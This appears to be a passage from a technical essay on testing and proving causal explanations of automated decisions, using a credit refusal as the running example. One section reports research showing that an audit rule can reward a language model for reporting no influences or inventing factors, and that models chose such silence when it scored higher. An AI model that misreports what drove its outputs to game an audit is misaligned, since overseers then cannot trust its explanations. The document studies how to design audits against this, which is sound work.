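Proving that an explanation left something out is much easier than proving that it left nothing out. A tester can refute "I considered only debt and account history" by finding one other fact that changes the decision, but can confirm it only by ruling out everything else. A loan file with 20 facts allows 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, even without varying the wording or the order.

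Randomness makes this harder. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations, as well as answers, can vary between identical runs, so the tester has to compare refusal rates over many runs. With 30 runs of each version, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily be chance. Detecting a difference of 5 points, say between two ethnic groups, takes about 1,600 runs of each version if the model refuses around half the time. A bias of that size would affect 5,000 out of every 100,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group.

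The choice of test also affects the result. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) checked whether models' explanations were consistent with their behaviour. The result depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem. A vendor who claims that a model's explanations are "90% faithful" should therefore have to name the test, the task and the number of runs.

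A lender that uses a language model can still support a narrower claim, one that gives the applicant something definite to check: "We changed your debt, your account history and your postcode, separately and together, and ran each version 100 times. The model refused almost every time unless we changed both your debt and your history." No number of such runs can establish that the language model used nothing else. A lender could safely say that about the three-line rule, because anyone can read the whole rule.

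## What a verified causal account has to show

Even when a lender publishes its credit rule, people may disagree about what caused a particular refusal. A *causal account* is a statement of what produced the decision, supported by interventions or proof. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one thing, with everything else kept the same, to see what follows. What the tester should change depends on which causal question the account must answer.

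### Inputs, mechanism and background

| Causal question | What a tester would change | Answer for the credit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What in the input made the model give this output? | Debt, account history, postcode | High debt and a short history, either of which was enough |
| What inside the model carried the effect? | A step or component of the software | The check on debt, the check on history or both, depending on how the software runs |
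| What in the world or the organisation brought the decision about? | The bureau's file, the cut-off for "high" debt, a reviewer's approval | The rule doesn't show this |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. In the earlier example of the bureau's mix-up, a true explanation of what the rule used did not reveal the mistake, and proof that the software worked as designed would not have revealed it either. Proof of the mix-up also doesn't show that it changed the decision, because the short history alone was enough to produce the same decision.

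Suppose another applicant has a long history and owes €21,000, and a manager lowered the cut-off for "high" debt from €25,000 to €20,000 in January. Tests on the current rule will show that the applicant's debt caused the refusal, but not that the manager's decision caused it too, although the lender would have granted the loan under the old cut-off. The board needs to know about the cut-off, even if the applicant mainly needs to know about the debt.

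Changing an input can also change the decision without changing the risk that the input is supposed to indicate. If the applicant's brother takes over a loan on paper and the applicant keeps paying him every month, the bureau's debt figure falls but the applicant is no more able to repay. A pay rise makes the applicant safer but doesn't change the decision, because the credit rule ignores it. People with new accounts may default more often because many of them have just moved or changed jobs, and keeping an account open for another year wouldn't fix that. Test applications can show that the applicant would have got the loan with less debt and an older account, but no number of them can show that the applicant would have been a safer borrower.

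Claims about the world usually depend on assumptions about what influences what. Kareem and Çeliktaş have a lender publish these assumptions in advance as a diagram, with an arrow for each influence, and mark which paths from gender to the loan decision are unacceptable. They then estimate the share of decisions that would change if the applicant's gender were different, counting only its effect along those paths. In simulated data with direct discrimination built in, the estimate was 43%. When they left the arrow for direct discrimination out of the diagram, the estimate was 1.2%, the same as in data with no built-in discrimination. Outsiders can object to a missing arrow if the diagram is published, but they can't detect the omission from the calculation.

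### Why the "but for" test finds no cause

The usual legal test for a cause is the "but for" test, under which a fact caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Changing only the debt or only the history would not have led to a loan, so under this test neither input caused the refusal, even though the rule uses nothing else. This is called *overdetermination*, and it arises whenever more than one sufficient reason is present.

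Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest fire with the same structure. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. Halpern is concerned with *actual causation*, the causes of one particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The definition that he developed with Judea Pearl has three conditions:

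1. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. In some permitted situation, changing the supposed cause changes the outcome.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

There are three main versions, which differ in the situations they permit under the second condition:

| Version | Permitted situations | Causes of the credit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | The tester may change other facts too, provided the outcome still follows from the supposed cause | High debt is one cause, short history is another |
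| Updated (2005) | As above, but the outcome must still follow if the tester makes only some of those other changes | High debt is one cause, short history is another |
| Modified (2015) | The tester may hold other facts at their actual values, but not change them | High debt and short history together are the cause, and each is only part of it |

Under the original and updated versions, the tester can assume that the account history was long. The debt then decides the outcome, so high debt is a cause, and by the same argument so is the short history. The modified version doesn't allow that assumption, because the history was in fact short. Only changing both facts leads to a loan, so the cause is the pair.

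The 2005 update addressed cases where a factor could have led to the outcome but did not. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have either high debt or a fraud flag that an employee has confirmed. One applicant has high debt and an unconfirmed fraud flag. Under the original version, the flag is a cause of the refusal, because it would have mattered if the debt had been low and an employee had confirmed the flag. The updated and modified versions exclude it.

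The modified version is the most useful for telling the applicant what to change. The more generous lender from the section on post-hoc methods refuses only people with both high debt and a short history. For that lender, each fact passes the "but for" test and is a cause under every version, so the applicant needs to fix only one of them. The modified version distinguishes the two lenders, which the Shapley values with a baseline applicant did not.

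For a regulator, though, the modified version could be a loophole. Suppose a lender refuses someone because of their high debt and their ethnicity, and either reason alone would have been enough. The lender could truthfully say that ethnicity made no difference to the outcome and was not a cause under Halpern's latest definition. A regulator should therefore ask for every part of a cause.

The answer can also depend on how the software runs. If it checks debt first and stops as soon as it finds a reason to refuse, it never looks at this applicant's history. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but most people say that only Suzy broke it. Similarly, under all three versions, debt caused this refusal and history did not. To show this under the modified version, the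 tester holds fixed the fact that the history check never triggered a refusal, then lowers the debt, which leaves nothing to trigger a refusal.

Software that stops early makes the same decisions as software that always checks both facts, so someone with only black-box access can't tell which one the lender uses. A letter that cited only the debt would describe the early-stopping software accurately but mislead the applicant about what to change.

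Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of attempts to improve on the Halpern-Pearl account and compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. A lender can avoid most of this dispute by reporting which changes would and would not have altered the decision, because people who disagree about what "cause" means can still agree on those.

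### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Overdetermined outcomes leave some people wanting a number for how much each fact mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility* using the original version of the definition:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for this fact to decide the outcome. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have had to switch for one vote to be decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

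For the credit refusal, the history would have to change before the debt became decisive, so k is 1 and the debt has a responsibility of 1/2. The history also has 1/2, and the postcode has 0. These numbers are not shares of a total, since at the more generous lender the debt and the history are both decisive and each has a responsibility of 1.

Factors that play different roles in a decision can have the same degree of responsibility. Suppose a lender requires a long history and also either low debt or a guarantor, and an applicant has none of these. Debt, history and the missing guarantor each have a responsibility of 1/2, because each becomes decisive after one other change. But the applicant can't get the loan without a longer history, whereas low debt and a guarantor are alternatives. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure with an example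 of this structure and proposes a value based on Shapley's method, which takes every combination of changes into account. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that degrees of responsibility match how people allocate responsibility, but only qualitatively. An applicant would learn more from a list of the changes that would lead to a loan.

*Blame* is more useful for questions about the organisation, because it accounts for what someone knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the degree of responsibility a person could expect their action to have, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

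Suppose a reviewer at the lender must approve every refusal, and approves one based only on a debt figure. If 2% of such figures are wrong and the reviewer knows nothing more, their blame for refusing a qualified applicant is 0.02. If the reviewer had read a warning from the bureau that half of that week's figures were wrong, their blame would be 0.5. Chockler and Halpern point out that the law may consider what someone should have known, so a reviewer who didn't read the warning might still be blamed. The decision record would need to show when the warning arrived and who received it.

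### Proving that a fact was enough

Lawyers have another way to handle overdetermination. Under the NESS test, a fact is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of facts that was sufficient for the outcome. High debt and a short history both pass, because each was sufficient by itself. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural definitions. Sufficiency also has a practical advantage, because a computer can prove it for some models.

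Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys methods for doing this. Let v be the applicant, f the model and S a set of inputs. S is a sufficient reason for the decision if:

for every possible applicant x who has the same values as v for all inputs in S, f(x) = f(v)

The explanation should also contain no unnecessary inputs, so removing any input from S would break the guarantee. The credit refusal has exactly two such explanations, high debt and a short history. To change the decision, the applicant has to remove every sufficient reason, so the strong counterfactual described earlier changes both facts.

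To prove that high debt was enough for the model to refuse a loan, someone translates the model into logical constraints and gives them to a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. The solver looks for an applicant with high debt to whom the model grants a loan. If it finds one, the claim is false and that applicant is a counterexample. If it establishes that none exists, the claim holds for every possible applicant, including those nobody tested. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) proposed this for any model that can be written as constraints a solver can handle.

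A common procedure starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to release them one at a time:

1. Release the postcode. The model still refuses everyone with high debt and a short history, so the postcode is unnecessary.
2. Release the debt. The model still refuses everyone with a short history, so the debt is unnecessary too.
3. Release the history. The solver finds an applicant who gets the loan, so the history has to stay.

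The explanation is "short history". If the software had tried to release the history before the debt, the explanation would have been "high debt". Both explanations are proven, so a lender that chooses the order can choose which one the applicant hears. A regulator that accepts proofs of this kind should ask for all the minimal sufficient reasons, or at least for the order the software used.

Software also can't save time by testing each input separately and releasing all those that pass. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that two inputs may each be irrelevant alone but critical together. In the credit refusal, the applicant's debt and history would each pass on their own, but releasing both would leave the explanation empty.

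These proofs take little computation for a decision tree, because the software only has to check that every branch ending in a loan requires something that contradicts the fixed facts. They are much harder for neural networks. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), each proof requires solving problems that are NP-complete, a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Marques-Silva replies that solvers often work well in practice on problems that look hopeless in theory. He knows what these solvers can do because he helped develop them, which also means he is not a neutral judge.

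Recent results partly support both. Boumazouza and colleagues used a laptop to explain the outputs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. Their method quickly calculates cautious bounds on a network's output, uses them to drop many pixels from the explanation at once, and then checks the rest with an exact solver. For one digit network, the explanations averaged 114 of the 784 pixels and took 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for the best earlier method. For one traffic-sign network, they took 138 seconds instead of 185. The researchers also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a *ResNet*, a deeper type of image network, on small colour photographs.

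*Explaining, Fast and Slow* instead begins with a simplified version of the network. Any sufficient reason for the simplified network also holds for the original, but it may include inputs the original doesn't need. The software therefore gradually restores detail until the explanation is minimal for both.

The guarantees for the digit and traffic-sign networks are narrower than those for the credit rule because they cover only small changes to each image. Pixels outside the explanation could vary by about 5% of their brightness range for digits and 1% for traffic signs. A similar proof for a credit model might show that high debt was enough to produce the decision as long as no other input changed by more than 5%. It would not cover an applicant whose income had just doubled. A lender that says it has "proved" an explanation should state the range that the proof covers.

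### Does an explanation need the internals?

A proof about inputs treats the model's inner workings as a means to an end. The 2024 Cardiff University blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* argues that most people don't need those workings. A driver can truthfully say the engine died because they forgot to press the clutch, without describing the physics. On this view, a good explanation identifies the best *point of intervention*, the change to the input that would have produced the desired result. Leaving out details makes an explanation false only if they affect which change that is.

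This is a good reply to Rudin's objection that a simplified account of a complex model can't be faithful. It also explains why an applicant doesn't need to know the order of the lender's checks, provided the letter names both facts. But the internals still matter. A developer has to locate a fault to remove it, and if a model has a rare behaviour that no test has triggered, its internals may be the only place to find evidence of it.

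### Changing things inside a model

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts responsible for some behaviour. To test a part, they use *activation patching*. They run the network on one input, replace the values the part produces with others, and see whether the output changes.

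A tiny network that has learned the credit rule can illustrate this. One internal unit switches on for high debt and another for a short history, and the network refuses if either is on. The tester takes an applicant with low debt and a long history, for whom both units are off, and copies those values into the run for the refused applicant:

| Units overwritten | Debt unit | History unit | Decision |
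|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | On | Refuse |
| Debt | Off | On | Refuse |
| History | On | Off | Refuse |
| Both | Off | Off | Grant |

Overwriting one unit at a time would suggest that neither unit matters. The problem with the "but for" test therefore also occurs inside the model, and testers have to overwrite combinations there too.

They also have to choose the replacement values. Setting a part to zero is simple, but the network may never have produced that value in training, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Using an average over many inputs partly avoids this problem, but the average may not correspond to any real case either.

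Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often circuits found in the usual way survive a stricter test. They looked for circuits in small image networks, including one from a dataset for guiding aircraft on taxiways, and required each circuit's output to stay close to the full network's. The usual method checks this on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used verification software to prove it for every input in a small region around the sample:

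| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Proven circuits that held | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Taxiway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

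The method guarantees the 100%, so the figures for the sampled circuits are more informative. Most of those circuits failed to match the network on some input very close to the ones on which they had passed. Proving circuits took a lot of computing time, but the proven circuits were only slightly larger and so almost as easy to read. Circuits tested with zeros or averages as replacement values did somewhat better when those values varied over a whole range, but still held in only 33–63% of cases.

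### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

Even a circuit that always matches the network may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example in which six components each produce a 0 or a 1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on. Suppose the two inputs are debt and postcode, and the components are:

| Component | Switches on when |
|---|---|
| 1 | Debt is high |
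| 2 and 3 | The applicant lives in the postcode |
| 4 and 5 | Exactly one of these two things is true |
| 6 | Never |

Components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do 4 and 5, so the network's output depends only on debt. Component 1 alone reproduces that output for every applicant, and so do components 2 and 4 together. If the applicant lives in the postcode, component 2 is on. Component 4 is off if their debt is high, which gives 1, and on if it is low, which gives 0.

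A lender accused of using postcodes could present component 1 as the mechanism and say that the postcode plays no part. Its accuser could present components 2 and 4 and say that the network reads the postcode and then corrects for it. Both circuits match the network perfectly. Researchers usually prefer the smaller circuit because it is easier to understand, but that doesn't show that the network relies on it more. The behaviour of the whole network shows that postcodes don't affect its decisions, but there may be no single mechanism that explains how it reaches them.

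*Causal abstraction* is a stricter way to test an explanation of how a network works internally. The researcher writes down a simple program, such as "check debt, check history, refuse if either check fails", and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each step. They then swap one part's values between two applicants and check whether the output changes as the program predicts. Such a test could refute a language model's description of its own arithmetic. If the description includes carrying a one when adding up a bank statement, the researcher can change the part that supposedly holds the carried digit. If the total stays the same, the description is probably wrong, unless another part of the network also supplies that digit.

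If the researcher uses a flexible model to match parts of the network to steps in the explanation, that model may do the calculation attributed to the network. The researcher should therefore fix the matching method in advance and try it on a network that can't do the task. If that network passes too, the test is not evidence for the explanation.

Another method is to draw an *attribution graph*, which maps how internal features influence each other and the output for one particular input. Researchers often draw it using a more readable substitute for part of the model. A connection in the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers have to confirm by intervening in the original.

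### Proofs about language models

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to turn claims about circuits in language models into proofs. The models were *transformers*, the design behind most current language models. The smallest had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and had to choose the closing quotation mark or bracket that matched an opening one. Somani wrote a simple program for each task and proved four properties over all 128 inputs:

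- The circuit always makes the same choice as the program.
- Irrelevant changes to the input don't alter the choice.
- Each connection in the circuit matters for at least one input.
- Small disturbances just before the output don't alter the choice.

The same approach failed on a model about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Circuits found in the existing model were often nearly right but made mistakes on new inputs. For brackets, the circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, so it explained very little.

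Somani therefore changed the model, removing some operations that are hard to verify and replacing attention heads with short, readable programs. In the new model, a circuit with three connections passed all four proofs for quotation marks over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The checks took 67 seconds. Somani says explicitly that the proof applies to this rebuilt model and these prompts, not to the original model.

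In the small model, Somani had also found that installing a readable program doesn't make the model use it. After ordinary retraining, the model performed the task correctly but had learned to bypass the program. Anyone who looked inside would have found a correct, readable rule that had no effect on the output. This is a serious risk for a lender, because a vendor could show it such a rule in good faith. Disabling the rule and checking whether the decisions change would show whether the model uses it.

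*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) takes a more general approach. It proves that the attention calculations in a common kind of transformer can be rewritten exactly as a network that processes text step by step, then approximates that network with a *weighted automaton*, a machine that moves between a limited number of states. Testing the automaton can provide formal guarantees, but so far only for a restricted kind of transformer. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for the most advanced models, though they expect the tools to improve. A lender that uses a commercial language model can't currently get a proof of why it refused someone.

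### What "verified" can mean

A vendor that calls an explanation "verified" could have done anything from rerunning the model once to proving a theorem. These are the main possibilities, from the weakest support for an explanation to the strongest:

| What the tester did | Claim that this supports |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the recorded output | This version of the system refuses when it receives these inputs |
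| Changed one input at a time | Changing this fact alone would, or would not, have changed the decision |
| Changed inputs in combination | These facts decided the outcome in all the combinations tested |
| Changed parts inside the model, alone and together | These parts carried the effect for the inputs and replacement values tested |
| Proved the claim for a limited range or list of inputs | There are no exceptions within that range or list |
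| Proved the claim for every possible input | There are no exceptions for this version of the model |

Running the credit rule on all eight combinations of debt, history and postcode proves how it behaves for every possible input. For a credit model with 20 numerical inputs, a proof might be possible over a limited range if the model is small enough. With a language model that reads free text, a lender can change facts in combination, and can also change the model's internal parts if it has access to them.

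The order is only a rough guide, because a proof about inputs may not cover the mechanism. A proof also covers only a mathematical copy of the software. Somani's proofs use exact fractions, while the running program rounds its numbers, so Somani also ran the small models on every input and compared the results. A lender with a proof should likewise replay real decisions to check that the copy matches the system in use.

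These tests cover only the model. Someone has to check the bureau's records to find out whether the debt figure was right, the meeting minutes to find out why a manager lowered the cut-off, and the times in the decision record to find out whether a reviewer read the file.

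## Checking an explanation from outside

Most of the tests in the previous section need access that only the lender or its vendor has. Outsiders usually have less, which limits what they can find out:

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One decision and its explanation | Whether the lender has the applicant's facts right and whether the explanation fits the decision | Whether the lender invented the reason |
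| Many people's decisions and explanations | In some cases, that a stated reason is false | Whether the other stated reasons are true |
| Black-box queries | Whether the explanation predicts the results of tests that the outsider chooses | Rare exceptions, and whether the lender really decides with the system it lets others test |
| The full model and its logs | How the system reached past decisions, by replay, inspection or (for small models) proof | Whether the inputs were true and the logs complete |

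An applicant usually has a single letter, but a court or authority can get much more. For example, a company that claims trade secrets in answer to a GDPR request has to hand over the protected material to the court or authority.

### One explanation

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its decisions over the internet to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but tells them it was because of their white shoes. The person can see that their shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

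A dishonest lender can do the same in three steps:

1. It decides however it likes, including on grounds that the law forbids.
2. It finds a second rule that ignores the forbidden inputs and gives the same decision for this one applicant.
3. It explains the second rule.

Such a rule always exists, because it has to match only one decision. Half of all the rules that ignore the forbidden inputs will match, since each rule that refuses the applicant can be paired with one that makes the opposite decision in every case. Debt and account history have four combinations, so 16 possible rules ignore the postcode, and 8 of them refuse someone with high debt and a short history.

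Suppose the lender in the credit refusal secretly refused loans to everyone in the applicant's postcode and granted them to everyone else. It could still send the letter about debt and account history, and nothing the applicant knows would contradict it. A more detailed letter wouldn't help, because Le Merrer and Trédan already assume that the explanation is complete and fits the applicant's data.

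### Many explanations

People who compare their letters have a better chance of detecting a false explanation. If someone from another postcode had high debt and a short history and got a loan, the applicant's letter is false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people, who match on every permitted input but get different decisions, an *incoherent pair*. Any lender that decides on forbidden grounds has at least one such pair among its possible applicants, but the two people may never apply or meet.

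To estimate how rare these pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data and treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (one input), age, and being a foreigner. They took 50 people and gave each of them the forbidden inputs of the other 49 in turn. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they swapped all four inputs, and in 0.27% when they swapped only sex and marital status. For a 99% chance of finding at least one change, a tester would need about 107 pairs at the higher rate and about 1,700 at the lower one. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.) A lender could block anyone it noticed sending hundreds of near-identical applications.

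The low rate also means sex and marital status rarely decided the outcome in these networks, so the discrimination that is hardest to find also affects the fewest people. Still, 0.27% is 270 changed decisions per 100,000 swaps.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many people would have to pool their letters to audit a lender's explanations in general. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and a *region*, the group of similar people to whom the rule applies. An explanation is bad if its rule fails to match the lender's decision for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. The auditor uses the decisions and explanations given to a random sample of customers to estimate how many explanations are bad.

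The auditor can test an explanation only against other customers in its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that any of the explanations uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of customers the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With far fewer, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations.

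The rule "we refuse anyone with high debt" covers half the population in the credit example, so about 50 of any 100 customers can help test it. But suppose a model has 20 independent inputs, and an explanation covers only people who are in the same half of the population as the applicant on every input. That is about one person in a million (2²⁰). A consumer group that collected a million letters could expect to find about one other person the explanation covers.

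An explanation sometimes has to cover a small region to be accurate. In a constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle one differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, an explanation with a straight boundary is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that maximum is about one person in 1.2 billion. Real credit data may be much easier to explain.

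Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of customers are "never in the position to audit explanations" when models have many inputs. This is convincing if auditing means certifying that a lender's explanations are generally sound. But a group can still refute an individual explanation if it finds the right pair of customers, and one proven lie could be enough to interest a regulator. Explanations that cover many people are also much easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, a method that looks for a large region in which the decision stays the same, can give auditable explanations for small tables of data. A regulator could therefore require lenders to state whom each explanation covers. SHAP values don't state this, so the analysis doesn't cover them, and another customer's decision can't clearly contradict them.

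### How many checks an auditor needs

An auditor with black-box access can invent applicants inside the region, so λ no longer matters much. The amount of work depends on how many explanations the auditor checks and how many tests each one needs.

If 1% of explanations are false and a check always recognises a false one, the chance that n random checks all miss is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, the same arithmetic as for replaying random records. The number grows if false explanations are rarer or the check is less reliable:

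| False explanations | Chance that a check recognises a false one | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |

An auditor's chance of finding a false explanation depends on which refusals are sampled, and hardly at all on the size of the lender. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people and gives 200 of them false explanations, all among the 2,000 refused applicants from one town. Checking 299 explanations spread across all refusals gives the auditor a 45% chance of finding a false one, while checking 29 from that town gives a 95% chance. An auditor who suspects a problem in a specific group should sample that group separately.

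Checking one explanation can take many queries. Changing one input at a time would miss both causes of the credit refusal, so the auditor also has to change pairs. Even with one replacement value per input, the fraud system's 87 inputs give 87 × 86 / 2 = 3,741 pairs and 105,995 groups of three to test. Testing each input alone and every pair for 299 explanations would take about 1.14 million queries. The fraud system handles 4.2 million payments a day, so it could process that many in a few hours. If the decisions came from a language model that cost one cent per query, they would cost about $11,400.

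Testing what the explanation claims often takes less work. According to the credit letter, high debt was enough for a refusal. The auditor can keep the debt high, copy all the other inputs from a randomly chosen real applicant, and do this 299 times. If the system refuses every time, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such applicants are exceptions. This works no matter how many inputs an exception depends on, but it would probably miss an exception that affects one applicant in 10,000. It also tests only whether high debt is enough, not the further claim that the lender used nothing else.

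Using real applicants' data makes it harder for a lender to treat test cases differently from real ones, as the attacks on LIME and SHAP did. The auditor should also mix in some past applications whose outcomes are already on record. If the new results differ from the recorded outcomes, the lender may have connected the auditor to a different system.

### Why checking only the stated reasons rewards silence

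Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* why it is a mistake for an auditor with a small budget to check only the reasons on the refusal notice. They ask a language model to answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the question influenced its answer. They define the *influence* of a factor, Δ, as the probability that the answer changes when a tester replaces that factor with a random alternative and leaves everything else unchanged.

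Under the lender's rule, an applicant with low debt and a long account history gets a loan. If a tester replaces the applicant's debt with that of a random person, the rule refuses the application half the time, so debt has an influence of 0.5. Account history also has an influence of 0.5 and the postcode has 0, so an accurate report is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

The tester estimates each influence from a small number n of replacements (three in the experiments) and deducts the squared difference between the report and the estimate. Zhang and colleagues call the result the Counterfactual Brier Score, after a standard way of scoring forecasts. If the model reports p for a factor, the expected deduction when the tester checks it is:

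(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term is measurement error, which the model can't influence. If the tester checks factors regardless of what the model reports, the model does best by reporting honestly, because that reduces the first term to zero.

Now suppose the tester can afford to check only one factor, and picks it with a probability proportional to the influence the model reported. The honest report costs 0.25/3 = 0.083 on average, because of measurement error. If the model reports zero for everything, the tester checks nothing and deducts nothing:

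| How the tester picks the factor | Honest report | All zeros |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the reported influence | −0.083 | 0 |
| At random | −0.056 | −0.222 |

One obvious remedy, a bonus for every reported factor that the tester checks, rewards the model for inventing factors. With a bonus of 0.25, a model that claims an influence of 0.3 for the postcode, when it has none, gains 0.25 − 0.3² = 0.16 whenever the tester checks it. For any factor with no influence, the model gains from a claim between zero and the square root of the bonus.

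Zhang and colleagues instead recommend a minimum rate of checks that doesn't depend on the report. The tester spends a share α of the budget on randomly chosen factors and can still direct the rest at the factors that the model reported. With m factors, they prove that honesty beats complete silence if:

α > 1/(1 + B), where B = n · ΣΔ · ΣΔ² / (m · ΣΔ²(1 − Δ))

They found that 10% was enough in almost all their test cases. It would not be enough for the successful loan applicant, for whom B is 2 and the random share has to exceed a third. If the tester tried 30 replacements per check instead of three, 5% would be enough.

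The theorem compares honesty only with complete silence, and smaller distortions can still raise the score. In the loan example with a random share of 40%, the honest report scores −0.072 on average. Adding a false influence of 0.1 for the postcode raises this to −0.070, because it diverts some checks to a factor that the tester can measure without error. Honesty is the best possible report only if the factors to check are chosen entirely at random, so an auditor who doesn't need to concentrate on particular factors should choose them that way.

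### The hiring example and the experiments

In Zhang and colleagues' running example, a manager has to choose between two candidates for a job that requires punctuality and strong qualifications. Candidate A is a 28-year-old White man who is punctual but has worked in the field for only three years. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman who has two more years of experience but turns up five minutes late. The model predicts that the manager will hire A.

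| Factor | Influence the model reports | Influence found by replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Behaviour (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |

Changing "White man" to "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, but removing the requirement to be punctual changes it to B. The squared errors add up to 1.00, an average of 0.20 per factor. Zhang and colleagues subtract this average from 1 to get a score of 0.80.

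They write that a model maximising its score would report all zeros here if the tester checked factors in proportion to their reported influence. Their own formula gives only a tie between that report and an honest one, because influences of exactly 0 or 1 leave no measurement error, so an honest report also loses nothing. Reporting all zeros scores higher only when some influences lie between 0 and 1. With a bonus, the same model would report influences of about 0.39 for identity and qualifications, which had no influence.

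For their experiments, they used five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families and 200 questions from each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Maths problems | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require several paragraphs | 0.783 |
| BBQ | Questions that test for social bias | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that require common sense | 0.458 |

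A model that reported 0.5 for every factor would score at least 0.75, because no error could exceed 0.5. On BBQ and StrategyQA, the models' reports scored below 0.75 on average.

Using the influences measured in these tests, Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the highest expected score. When checks followed the report, the agent set 36.9% of factors to zero. When checks were random, it always reported honestly, and when only 10% were random, it reported honestly for about 98% of factors. The researchers also had the real models choose from a menu of reports. With the expected score printed next to each option, the models nearly always chose silence when checks followed the report and honesty when checks were random, which mostly shows that they can find the largest number in a list. They chose the honest report much less often when they had to work out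 the incentives from a description of the rule.

So current language models may rarely exploit a bad audit rule on their own, but a lender's lawyers would quickly see how to. If a regulator only checks the reasons listed on the notice, it won't catch a lender that leaves out the postcode.

The definition of influence is also limited because, like the test by Matton and colleagues, it is based on changing one factor at a time. Under this definition, a correct explanation of the credit refusal would therefore score lower. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses interactions between factors. Their results for individual factors also varied noticeably with the wording of the replacements.

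A replacement can change more than the tester intends. In one BBQ question, Helen does badly on the maths part of an interview and John does well. The model answered that John is good at maths and reported that gender had no influence, but its answer changed when the tester altered the candidates' identities. Zhang and colleagues treat this as hidden reliance on gender. If the tester swapped the two names, however, Helen became the one who did well, so an unbiased model would also have changed its answer.

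### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Lenders often refuse outside access because their models are confidential. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use one to show that a lender computed a LIME explanation correctly:

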